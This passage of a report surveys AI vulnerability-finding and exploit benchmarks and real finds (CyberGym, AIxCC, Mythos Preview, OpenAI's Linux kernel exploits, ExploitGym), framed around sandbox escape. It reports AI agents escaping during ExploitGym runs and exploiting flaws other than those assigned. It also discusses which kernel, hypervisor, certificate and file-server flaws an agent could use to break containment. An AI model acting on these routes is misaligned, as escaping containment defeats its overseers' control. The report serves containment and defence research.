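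Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score in the first full run, 17.9%, without extended reasoning. GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extensive reasoning on a random fifth of the tasks. Agents did worst when triggering the flaw required a long input, which usually means the program takes complicated files. Some failures were unrelated to security skill. For example, o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation when there was no user to give it.

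| Model | CyberGym score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% (300 tasks) | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | OpenAI, June 2026 |

The last row comes second-hand from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, which also gives 83.8% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. The developers tested their own models with their own agent set-ups, so a two-point gap between companies means little. A rise from about 20% to over 80% within a year is far too large to attribute to differences in testing.

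The 2025 results also bear on how independent repeated attempts are, which affects the chance that one of many agents escapes. The eleven models together solved 27.2% of the tasks, while the best one alone solved 17.9%. When Wang and colleagues ran a single model, GPT-4.1, inside four different agent programs, the four had similar scores but solved different tasks, and their combined total of 18.4% was nearly double the best individual result. So one model can find different flaws because of chance or changes in the software around it. This is evidence against treating many copies of a model as a single attempt, but the models of 2025 failed most tasks, and results would have less room to vary for a model that solves 85% of them.

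GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in about 9% of the tasks when it had the description, but in only 3.5% without it. An agent looking for a way out of its sandbox has no description, so the lower figure is closer to its situation. That figure slightly understates discovery, because an agent received no credit for finding a different flaw in the same program. The scores above 80% all come from the version with the description. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, tests more of the work by requiring agents to discover a flaw, prove it and patch it.

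### The AI Cyber Challenge: the task

Flaws from public records may be in a model's training data. DARPA avoided most of this problem by having people write new flaws for its AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US health research agency, and with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each team had to build a system that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software without human help while it runs. Forty-two teams entered. Seven won $2 million each in the semifinal and advanced to the final (DARPA, 2024).

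The most detailed account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they are quite critical of the results.

The final lasted about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers used real software projects written in C and Java, among them the data-transfer program curl, the Linux component systemd and the network analyser Wireshark. They planted 63 flaws of 34 different types, including memory errors and ways to read files outside a permitted folder. Most were new flaws, written by hand and modelled on past ones, so that a model could not reproduce a known answer. Eight of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaw and were included in case a system found a real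 one.

In some challenges a system had to search a whole project, while in others it received a recent change to the code and had to check whether the change had introduced a flaw. Each project came with harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software, and a system had to trigger the flaw through one of them. The harnesses therefore showed where the input would enter the program.

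Systems earned up to two points for a proof of a flaw, meaning an input that caused a crash or other forbidden behaviour. A patch was worth up to six, because DARPA wanted tools for defenders. Systems also earned up to a point for judging whether a warning from an automatic code checker was real. They could earn seven points for grouping a proof, a patch and a warning that belonged to the same flaw, or lose up to seven if the grouping was wrong. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of all seven teams, so a patch that stopped only one team's crashing input would probably fail. They also cut the scores of inaccurate systems, but a system that was right half the time lost only 6%.

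### How the finalists searched

All seven systems used fuzzing, and most also had a language model read the code and propose places where it might go wrong. Other tools then filtered the list, for example by tracing whether outside input could reach the suspicious line. An agent then tried to write an input that triggered the flaw. Zhang, Park and colleagues noticed that whenever teams wanted a model to produce inputs, they had it write a short Python script to generate them instead of writing the inputs directly.

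Each method helped the other. An input from the model that doesn't cause a crash may still reach code deep in the program, and a fuzzer can then make thousands of small changes to that input. When a fuzzer can't get past a check in the code, a model can read the check and write an input that satisfies it. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, also used a tool that treats the conditions in the code as equations and solves them to find an input that makes the program follow a chosen path.

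Teams differed in how much they relied on AI models. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mostly on fuzzing and used models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. Theori relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* report, a member of the team said its system would still work without its non-AI parts. The team called All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain used very little fuzzing. It wrote 23 strategies for its models, and AI wrote over 90% of the system's code.

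### What they found, and at what cost

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws, a number still used in some accounts, including a later conversation among DARPA officials. Patches took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better models and engineering probably both contributed to the improvement, but the tasks had also changed and the organisers had relaxed their limits on computing.

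Every team also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C code and twelve in Java, and eleven patches for them. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18 in the meantime. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in ten projects and found that twelve of the flaws had been patched.

DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any single success, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a grouping, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each, which is still cheap for anyone with a serious reason to want a new flaw. This figure overstates the cost of discovery, because the money also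 paid for patches, duplicated work and the real flaws, but it is a better guide than $152 to what one new flaw cost.

Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects, which gives a baseline for judging how much AI contributed. The conditions were favourable, with up to six hours on only those harnesses that led to a planted flaw. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 that it missed, and Zhang, Park and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models. Triggering some of these flaws required a correctly structured PDF or spreadsheet file, and others lay behind text encodings or compression that a fuzzer's random changes almost never get right.

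Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the system a recent change to the code. Models seem particularly good at checking a small piece of code when they know it is new. An agent in a sandbox could get a similar hint if it can read the public change history of the software that contains it.

The final tested whether a system could run unattended for six days as much as how well it could find flaws, and simple breakdowns decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta scored 393 points and second-placed Trail of Bits scored 219, but the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through. The Lacrosse system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Some systems discarded valid proofs of a flaw because the crash occurred only on the second run. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would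 have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably.

An agent trying to escape would work under different conditions from a competing team. It would have a command line instead of a team's computing cluster, and no harnesses, but it wouldn't have to manage dozens of projects at once. The teams also used language models from 2025, so their find rate is weak evidence about the limits of a model from late 2026.

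The headline number understates how hard patching was. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two simpler agents a proof for every flaw and checked the patches by hand. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one altered the colours of an image. The finalists' accuracy varied widely, with Team Atlanta at 84% and Theori at 32%.

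### The released systems

Four of the seven systems became open source on the day DARPA announced the results, and the other three followed. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their systems into software for critical infrastructure.

The finalists designed their systems for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which makes them hard to use for the many open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers with ordinary computers. Zhang, Park and colleagues describe these demands as barriers to adoption and point to a follow-up project, OSS-CRS, that is trying to give the systems common interfaces. Trail of Bits (2025) put its own cost at $181 per competition point, which it considered very efficient, but its system still made over 100,000 requests to language models.

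### Limits of a test with a known answer

The agent in such a test can usually assume that there is something to find. Cybench includes a solution script for every task to make sure that it can be solved. A sandbox may have no flaw that the agent can find, so the agent has to decide when to stop searching. Irregular has a second set of challenges built on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to success. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in the set with known answers. On the second set it did better than the model before it, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest group.

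Leakage of the benchmark's flaws into training data is now harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on flaws made public before and after their training data ended and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it had only eight successes on the newer flaws, so the drop could be chance. The newest flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025, however, so models trained on later text may have seen descriptions and fixes for all of them, and the scores above 80% lack the check against leakage that the early scores had.

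In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory of the historical vulnerabilities may explain some of the drop, but the new flaws may also have been harder. Such memory could still help an agent escape a sandbox whose operator is slow to patch public flaws, though it wouldn't help the agent exploit an unknown one.

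Benchmarks also become less informative once the best models score close to 100%, because they can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that people who compared GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview often relied on nearly saturated benchmarks, where the two looked alike, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Scores that level off near 100% are therefore not evidence that models have stopped improving.

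These exercises have no active defenders, so an agent can try a hundred noisy attacks and lose only time. In a well-monitored laboratory, the first might set off an alarm. The research institute RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests should go beyond CTFs and passive targets and include active defenders. When outside testers examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. They noted, however, that the network had none of the defensive tools that many real ones have.

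The targets also differ from a good sandbox. CyberGym covers memory errors, almost all in C and C++ programs, and its sanitizers turn even the smallest such error into a visible crash. A real attacker would still have to turn that crash into control of the program, and gVisor is written in Go, which prevents most of these errors. The tests provide little evidence about misconfigured proxies or exposed control channels, which may be the easier way out. The same outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was highly capable at escaping sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or misconfigurations. It found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with current patches, but they had tested an early snapshot with a limited token budget, and its performance was still improving with more tokens when it reached the limit.

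## Unknown flaws that AI systems have found in real software

A model can't have memorised a zero-day that it reports, because nobody had published the flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give this as a reason for testing Anthropic's model on real software after it had nearly saturated their benchmarks. Flaws in real software are also more relevant to containment, because operators build sandboxes from real kernels, hypervisors and network services. But there is no complete list of real software's flaws to check reports against, so someone has to confirm each find.

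### The first finds

Google's agent Big Sleep found its first real-world zero-day in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* describes how Sean Heelan, a security researcher, found one the next year with the help of OpenAI's model o3. Heelan was testing models on a flaw he already knew about. o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines from ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and it reported a flaw he hadn't known about. The new flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

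A person still did much of the work. Heelan chose which part of the kernel to examine, and o3 had no tools, so it couldn't run anything to test its idea. It found the flaw in only 8% of runs. At that rate, fifty independent runs would have a 98% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but a person would then have to work out which of the fifty answers were right.

### How Anthropic searched with Claude Mythos Preview

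By April 2026, Mythos Preview could do most of this itself. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, then gave the model a command line and a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model repeatedly read code and tested guesses, then either produced a report with a demonstration or reported finding nothing.

To search a large project, the researchers first had the model score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5. Starting with the highest-scored files, they gave each copy of the model a different file to start from, so that hundreds of copies wouldn't all report the same flaw. Finally, a fresh copy read each report and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

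The researchers concentrated on memory errors, which are easy to confirm automatically and common in critical software because so much of it is written in C and C++. Heavy auditing had already removed most of the easily found ones from these programs, so those that remained were a good test.

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe is the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD's networking code. The kernel checked only one end of a range of numbers supplied by the sender, which was normally harmless. Mythos Preview found that an extreme value could overflow a later comparison, so that two contradictory conditions both came out true and the kernel crashed. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it remotely, but the flaw doesn't let an attacker take control.

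FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, had a 16-year-old flaw in its code for a popular video format. A programming shortcut from 2003 became a vulnerability when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. The flaw appears only when a video frame has a very unrealistic structure, which a fuzzer's random changes would almost never produce. The flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes where they don't belong, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

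Mythos Preview found a much more serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied incoming data into a space too small for it, which let anyone who could reach the server over the network take full control without logging in. The model found this 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit after several hours of scanning, with no human help after the first request. The mistake was fairly ordinary. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such code because they assume someone has already checked it, whereas a model can check every important file.

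These examples came from a very small public sample, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. For many of the others, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. When they later release the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which would show that they had written it by April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real.

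### Project Glasswing and its 129,000 flaws

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing to give the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. A month later Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

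The totals in October were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found 5,500 more in its own scans of open-source software between April and October. About a quarter of these, more than 33,000, were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that it covers 33 organisations, an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

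It's unclear what the partners counted. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that 93,450 CVEs were published worldwide in 2026 up to early November. So 33 organisations reported more flaws in four months than were added to the CVE catalogue in ten. The most likely explanation is that most of the 129,000 were in the companies' own websites and internal services, where flaws don't normally get a CVE. The number is therefore evidence that AI search has become very productive for companies, but almost no evidence of how many flaws remain in kernels or hypervisors.

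Calling the flaws "verified" doesn't add much assurance either, since the same organisations apparently found, verified and reported them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details, and the complaint applies even more strongly to the October survey. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Some evidence suggests that it was at least better than its predecessor. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But that comparison involves only Anthropic's models, and Mozilla may not have searched equally hard both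 times.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's largest search covered only the Linux kernel, which makes its figures easier to interpret. In June 2026 OpenAI reported 24 privilege-escalation exploits for the kernel, according to The Hacker News (2026). ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives 166 for a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol. In mid-October a newer model produced exploits for 948 separate flaws. OpenAI spent more than twice as much on the October run as on the July one, which accounts for part of the increase.

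Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the October run worked. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that a user with few rights can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read those parts and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw inside an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. (ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* gives 1,726, but 1,724 fits OpenAI's published success rate of 74.7%.) The last agents attacked machines running an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its usual protections on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gave a normal user administrator rights, using 948 distinct flaws.

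OpenAI didn't name the model in its research post. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* likened the post to guerrilla marketing for a coming product. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers and credited it with the 948 exploits.

OpenAI counts 588 of the 948 flaws as previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By the end of the ten-day analysis, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948, and people were reporting or discussing another 299 in public. Subtracting both groups from 948 leaves 588, so "previously unknown" seems to mean that the flaw wasn't yet public when the analysis ended.

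If the other 360 came mainly from other researchers, then separate searchers had found 38% of the same flaws at about the same time. This is far above the 5.7% a year that the RAND researchers found for human-made zero-day exploits, though the two figures measure different things. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, partly because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. VulnCheck's audit also found that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in the public part of Anthropic's list were duplicates.

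SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which people attack popular software with new exploits. Contestants then withdrew five of the six entries against Firefox. They may have been relying on that flaw, although the withdrawals don't prove it.

The kernel seems to have been dense with exploitable flaws, with at least 948 in a small part of code that people have studied for decades. But different AI searchers apparently find many of the same flaws, so a laboratory is safer if it searches first and patches its own sandboxes immediately. If it waits for the public fix, it may be running a kernel with flaws that several models can already find.

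### How to confirm a find

A model's own report is the weakest evidence that a flaw is real. For memory errors, sanitizers provide much more reliable evidence. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. Logic flaws have no comparable check. A login page may let in an unauthorized user without crashing or misusing memory, so a person or another model has to judge what the code was supposed to do.

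A working exploit is stronger evidence than a crash because it demonstrates the harm. Someone reading FreeBSD's source code might have dismissed its file-server flaw, since compilers usually add a check that stops this kind of overflow. The compiler hadn't added one here, and Carlini and colleagues noticed only because the exploit worked. A working exploit can still be credited to the wrong flaw. In an early OpenAI run, agents claimed 200 successful attacks on the kernel, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. Although those agents did get administrator rights, the misattribution would inflate a count of distinct flaws, and OpenAI added an independent check to catch it.

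It is harder to establish how severe a flaw is than whether it exists. The model usually gives the first severity rating. In April, Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. The Indian Express reports that in a larger review in May, Anthropic and six outside firms assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, which means they downgraded about three in ten of the real flaws. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the larger one is probably the better guide, and it suggests that counts of "critical" flaws based on the model's own ratings are too high.

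A program's maintainers make the final decision on whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability, and they can be much harsher. By November, curl's maintainers had published their responses to 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet judged nine, so they had accepted 24% of the 25 they had judged. From an earlier scan with Mythos, they had accepted one report out of five.

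Part of the gap between 24% and 90.6% comes from human review. The November reports came through OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to maintainers without a person at Anthropic checking them first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws by October. Curl also has unusually few real flaws left, so if a model raises the same number of false alarms in every program, they will make up a larger share of its reports on curl. Careful maintainers may also define a vulnerability more strictly than a contractor does.

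VulnCheck questions Anthropic's latest claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, because the list contains many duplicates and withdrawn reports. The 419 withdrawn reports are a fair objection, but a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so duplicates reduce the number of new discoveries without showing that the model was wrong. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it could attribute to Anthropic. That is relevant to the danger from criminals, but an AI agent in a sandbox could use a flaw that no criminal has exploited.

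Some of the strongest independent evidence comes from Mozilla, which gave a high-severity rating to 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers had found with GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular, an outside tester, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a memory error in a widely used open-source database and turned it into an exploit that ran code on the server. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* describes a kernel flaw that gives administrator rights across several versions of Linux. The developers of Xint Code found it after using a language model to examine the kernel for "about an hour".

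### What a find costs

The developers have published some of their computing costs, but not the wages of the people who set up the searches and checked the results.

| Search | Computing cost | Result | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD (Carlini and colleagues) | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | A few hundred dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Linux, July (ENTER.CO) | $513,690 | 166 exploits | About $3,100 |
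| OpenAI's newer model on Linux, October (Help Net Security) | $1,213,430 | 948 exploits | $1,279 |
| The same system on a hardened Linux kernel (Help Net Security) | $32,936 | 21 exploits | About $1,570 |

The Linux rows overstate the cost of finding a flaw because they include the cost of writing exploits and, in October, patches. Dividing the October bill by the 1,724 flaws that the agents reproduced gives about $700 per flaw. Even the full cost is small compared with contest prizes for a Linux privilege-escalation exploit, which have historically been $20,000 at Pwn2Own and $70,000 at TyphoonPWN.

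Average costs are the right figures to use here because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find the OpenBSD flaw. The successful run cost less than $50. An agent in a sandbox would face the same problem, with only its own token budget unless many copies shared the search.

Checking a suspected flaw can cost far less than finding and exploiting one. A tool that Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel took about 22 minutes and $3.60 on average to verify each suspected flaw, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. At that price, checking all 2,308 of OpenAI's candidate flaws would cost about $8,300. Human review will therefore probably remain the main expense for defenders who want reliable reports. An agent trying to escape containment could skip that review because it only needs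 an attack that works.

### Which of these flaws are in sandbox software

Most of the 129,000 flaws are probably unrelated to sandboxes, and so is FFmpeg unless an operator uses it to process an agent's files. The Linux kernel is the clearest exception, because a flaw that gives a normal user control of the kernel may also let an agent escape its container.

It is unknown how many of the 948 flaws would work from inside a container. OpenAI's agents attacked from an ordinary account on a desktop system, whereas a container's rules block some of the system calls that those exploits may need. The test on a hardened kernel, adapted from Google's kernelCTF programme, is closer to a well-maintained sandbox. KernelCTF pays for attacks on a Linux kernel with extra protections and fewer exposed features. The system still produced 21 exploits in 112 hours, at a cost per exploit only about a quarter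 higher than on the desktop. For comparison, kernelCTF had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this type from all its participants in 2026. These results suggest that hardening a shared kernel reduces the number of usable flaws but doesn't bring it near zero.

An agent behind gVisor's Sentry should be unable to reach most of these flaws. After the run, OpenAI advised adding layers such as gVisor and Firecracker. It also warned that anyone well resourced who has a low-privileged account on an unpatched system should be treated as having administrator rights.

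Browsers have their own sandbox, which keeps the code in a web page away from the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues report exploitable flaws in every major browser, and SiliconANGLE lists five in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than ten in WebKit, the basis of Safari. An agent with a command line isn't confined by a browser's sandbox, so these flaws matter for containment mainly when an operator uses a browser engine to run an agent's code. They could also matter if an employee opens a web page the agent wrote.

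The FreeBSD flaw is the most worrying of the network flaws. An operator might reasonably let sandboxes use a shared file server, and an agent could have taken over a vulnerable one without needing a password. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also flagged patterns matching four of six flaws that maintainers later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program that handles name lookups on local networks. Flaws in dnsmasq could weaken control over outbound traffic if an operator relies on it to decide which outside addresses an agent can look up. The OpenBSD flaw could crash a firewall, but that would normally cut the agent off from the internet instead of letting it through.

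The evidence on proxies and package repositories is less specific. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found ways to gain administrator access to web applications without logging in, but they don't name the products. They also describe flaws in popular encryption libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates, which are digital proofs of identity. Proxies and internal services often check certificates before accepting a connection, so an agent with a forged one could get past a check between two parts of a laboratory's network.

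Models have also found flaws in virtual machines, which are supposed to be the stronger barrier. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports several zero-days, found with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the latest source code of the hypervisor QEMU and the libraries it uses. Anthropic found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that runs virtual machines, and Carlini and colleagues say that this monitor was in production use. It was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in one of the places where code that deals with hardware has to bypass the language's protections. The flaw lets a program inside the virtual machine write to the memory of a process on the host, which the barrier should prevent. Carlini and colleagues say that it would be easy to crash the host this way, but Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working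 exploit.

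## Experiments in turning flaws into working exploits

Few flaws become working exploits, and Mythos Preview did not turn the flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor into one. Carlini and colleagues describe an internal Anthropic test in which models attack about a thousand open-source projects through roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers grade the worst crashes on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and gained full control of ten programs, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, gained full control of none.

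### What the protections prevent

Developers expect some flaws to remain, so modern systems have protections that make flaws harder to exploit. A memory error often lets an attacker take just one forbidden action, such as reading or overwriting a few bytes. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what is stored where. A stack canary is a secret value stored beside the address the program will return to when it finishes a function. An overflow that reaches this address normally changes the canary too, and the program shuts down when it detects the change. FreeBSD's file server lacked this check, which is partly why Mythos Preview could exploit it.

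Other protections limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, has a "heap sandbox" that stops a corrupted object from pointing directly at memory outside a set region. Chrome also runs web page code in separate processes, and the operating system restricts what those processes can do. An attacker who takes over V8 therefore usually needs another flaw to read the user's files.

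Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview combining two, three or four flaws to gain administrator rights on Linux. One flaw might reveal where the kernel is in memory, and another might let the attacker change the data that records a user's rights.

They also predict that protections that only make an attack tedious will weaken, because a model can work through the tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain useful, and they count address randomisation as one.

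### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in real software. When given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). GPT-3.5, several open-source models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none. The targets included Python packages, online platforms and container management systems, according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025).

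GPT-4's 87% success rate depended heavily on the descriptions. Without them, it exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). The sample was also very small. Even if the flaws had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The flaws may well have been easy ones, since agents in the later CVE-Bench test exploited only 13% of that test's flaws when given public information about them. The comparison with scanners is weak too, because a scanner can't read a written description and plan an attack from it.

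The study showed that a 2024 model could sometimes exploit a publicly documented flaw in an unpatched system, but it gave little reason to fear that GPT-4 would break out of an up-to-date sandbox.

### ExploitGym

A much larger test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), appeared two years later. It collected 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academics at three American universities and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy designed the test. Co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

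The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to attack a separate target that holds a secret string. To read the string, the agent has to run code with rights it shouldn't have. An AI judge also reads the record of the attempt to check whether the agent used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

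The kernel tasks are the most relevant to containment because the agent's program starts inside a sandbox that restricts its rights, much as a container does, and has to exploit the kernel to get out. The models' results also differed most on these tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

Over the whole set, with the adjustable protections off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and the newer Opus 4.7 on only seven. Opus 4.7 often failed because it decided early that a flaw wasn't exploitable and stopped. The researchers turned off the developers' safety filters for these runs. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. An operator who relies on such filters for containment would lose that defence whenever staff test the model without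 them.

An agent trying to escape could use any flaw that works, so counting only exploits of the assigned flaw understates its ability. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secret strings and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, but many of these attempts used a different flaw. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for another. Some of these alternatives may have been known flaws in old versions of the software, so they may not all be new discoveries.

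More time also helped the stronger model, Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, it was still producing new exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour. Computing costs were modest, at about $35 per task for GPT-5.5, or roughly $260 per success once failures are included.

OpenAI's later scores are higher, but they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with security training, and 25.95% for ordinary GPT-5.5. Ordinary GPT-5.5 had scored 13% in the academic test, or 23% if every retrieved string is counted. Looser scoring could therefore explain most of the gap between its two results, but so could more time or better tools.

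OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August after agents had escaped during ExploitGym runs, describes a new internal version of the test with stronger isolation and monitoring. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on this version. GPT-5.6-Cyber's published score of 32.1% is below the 39.5% that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June, so the new version must be harder or more strictly marked.

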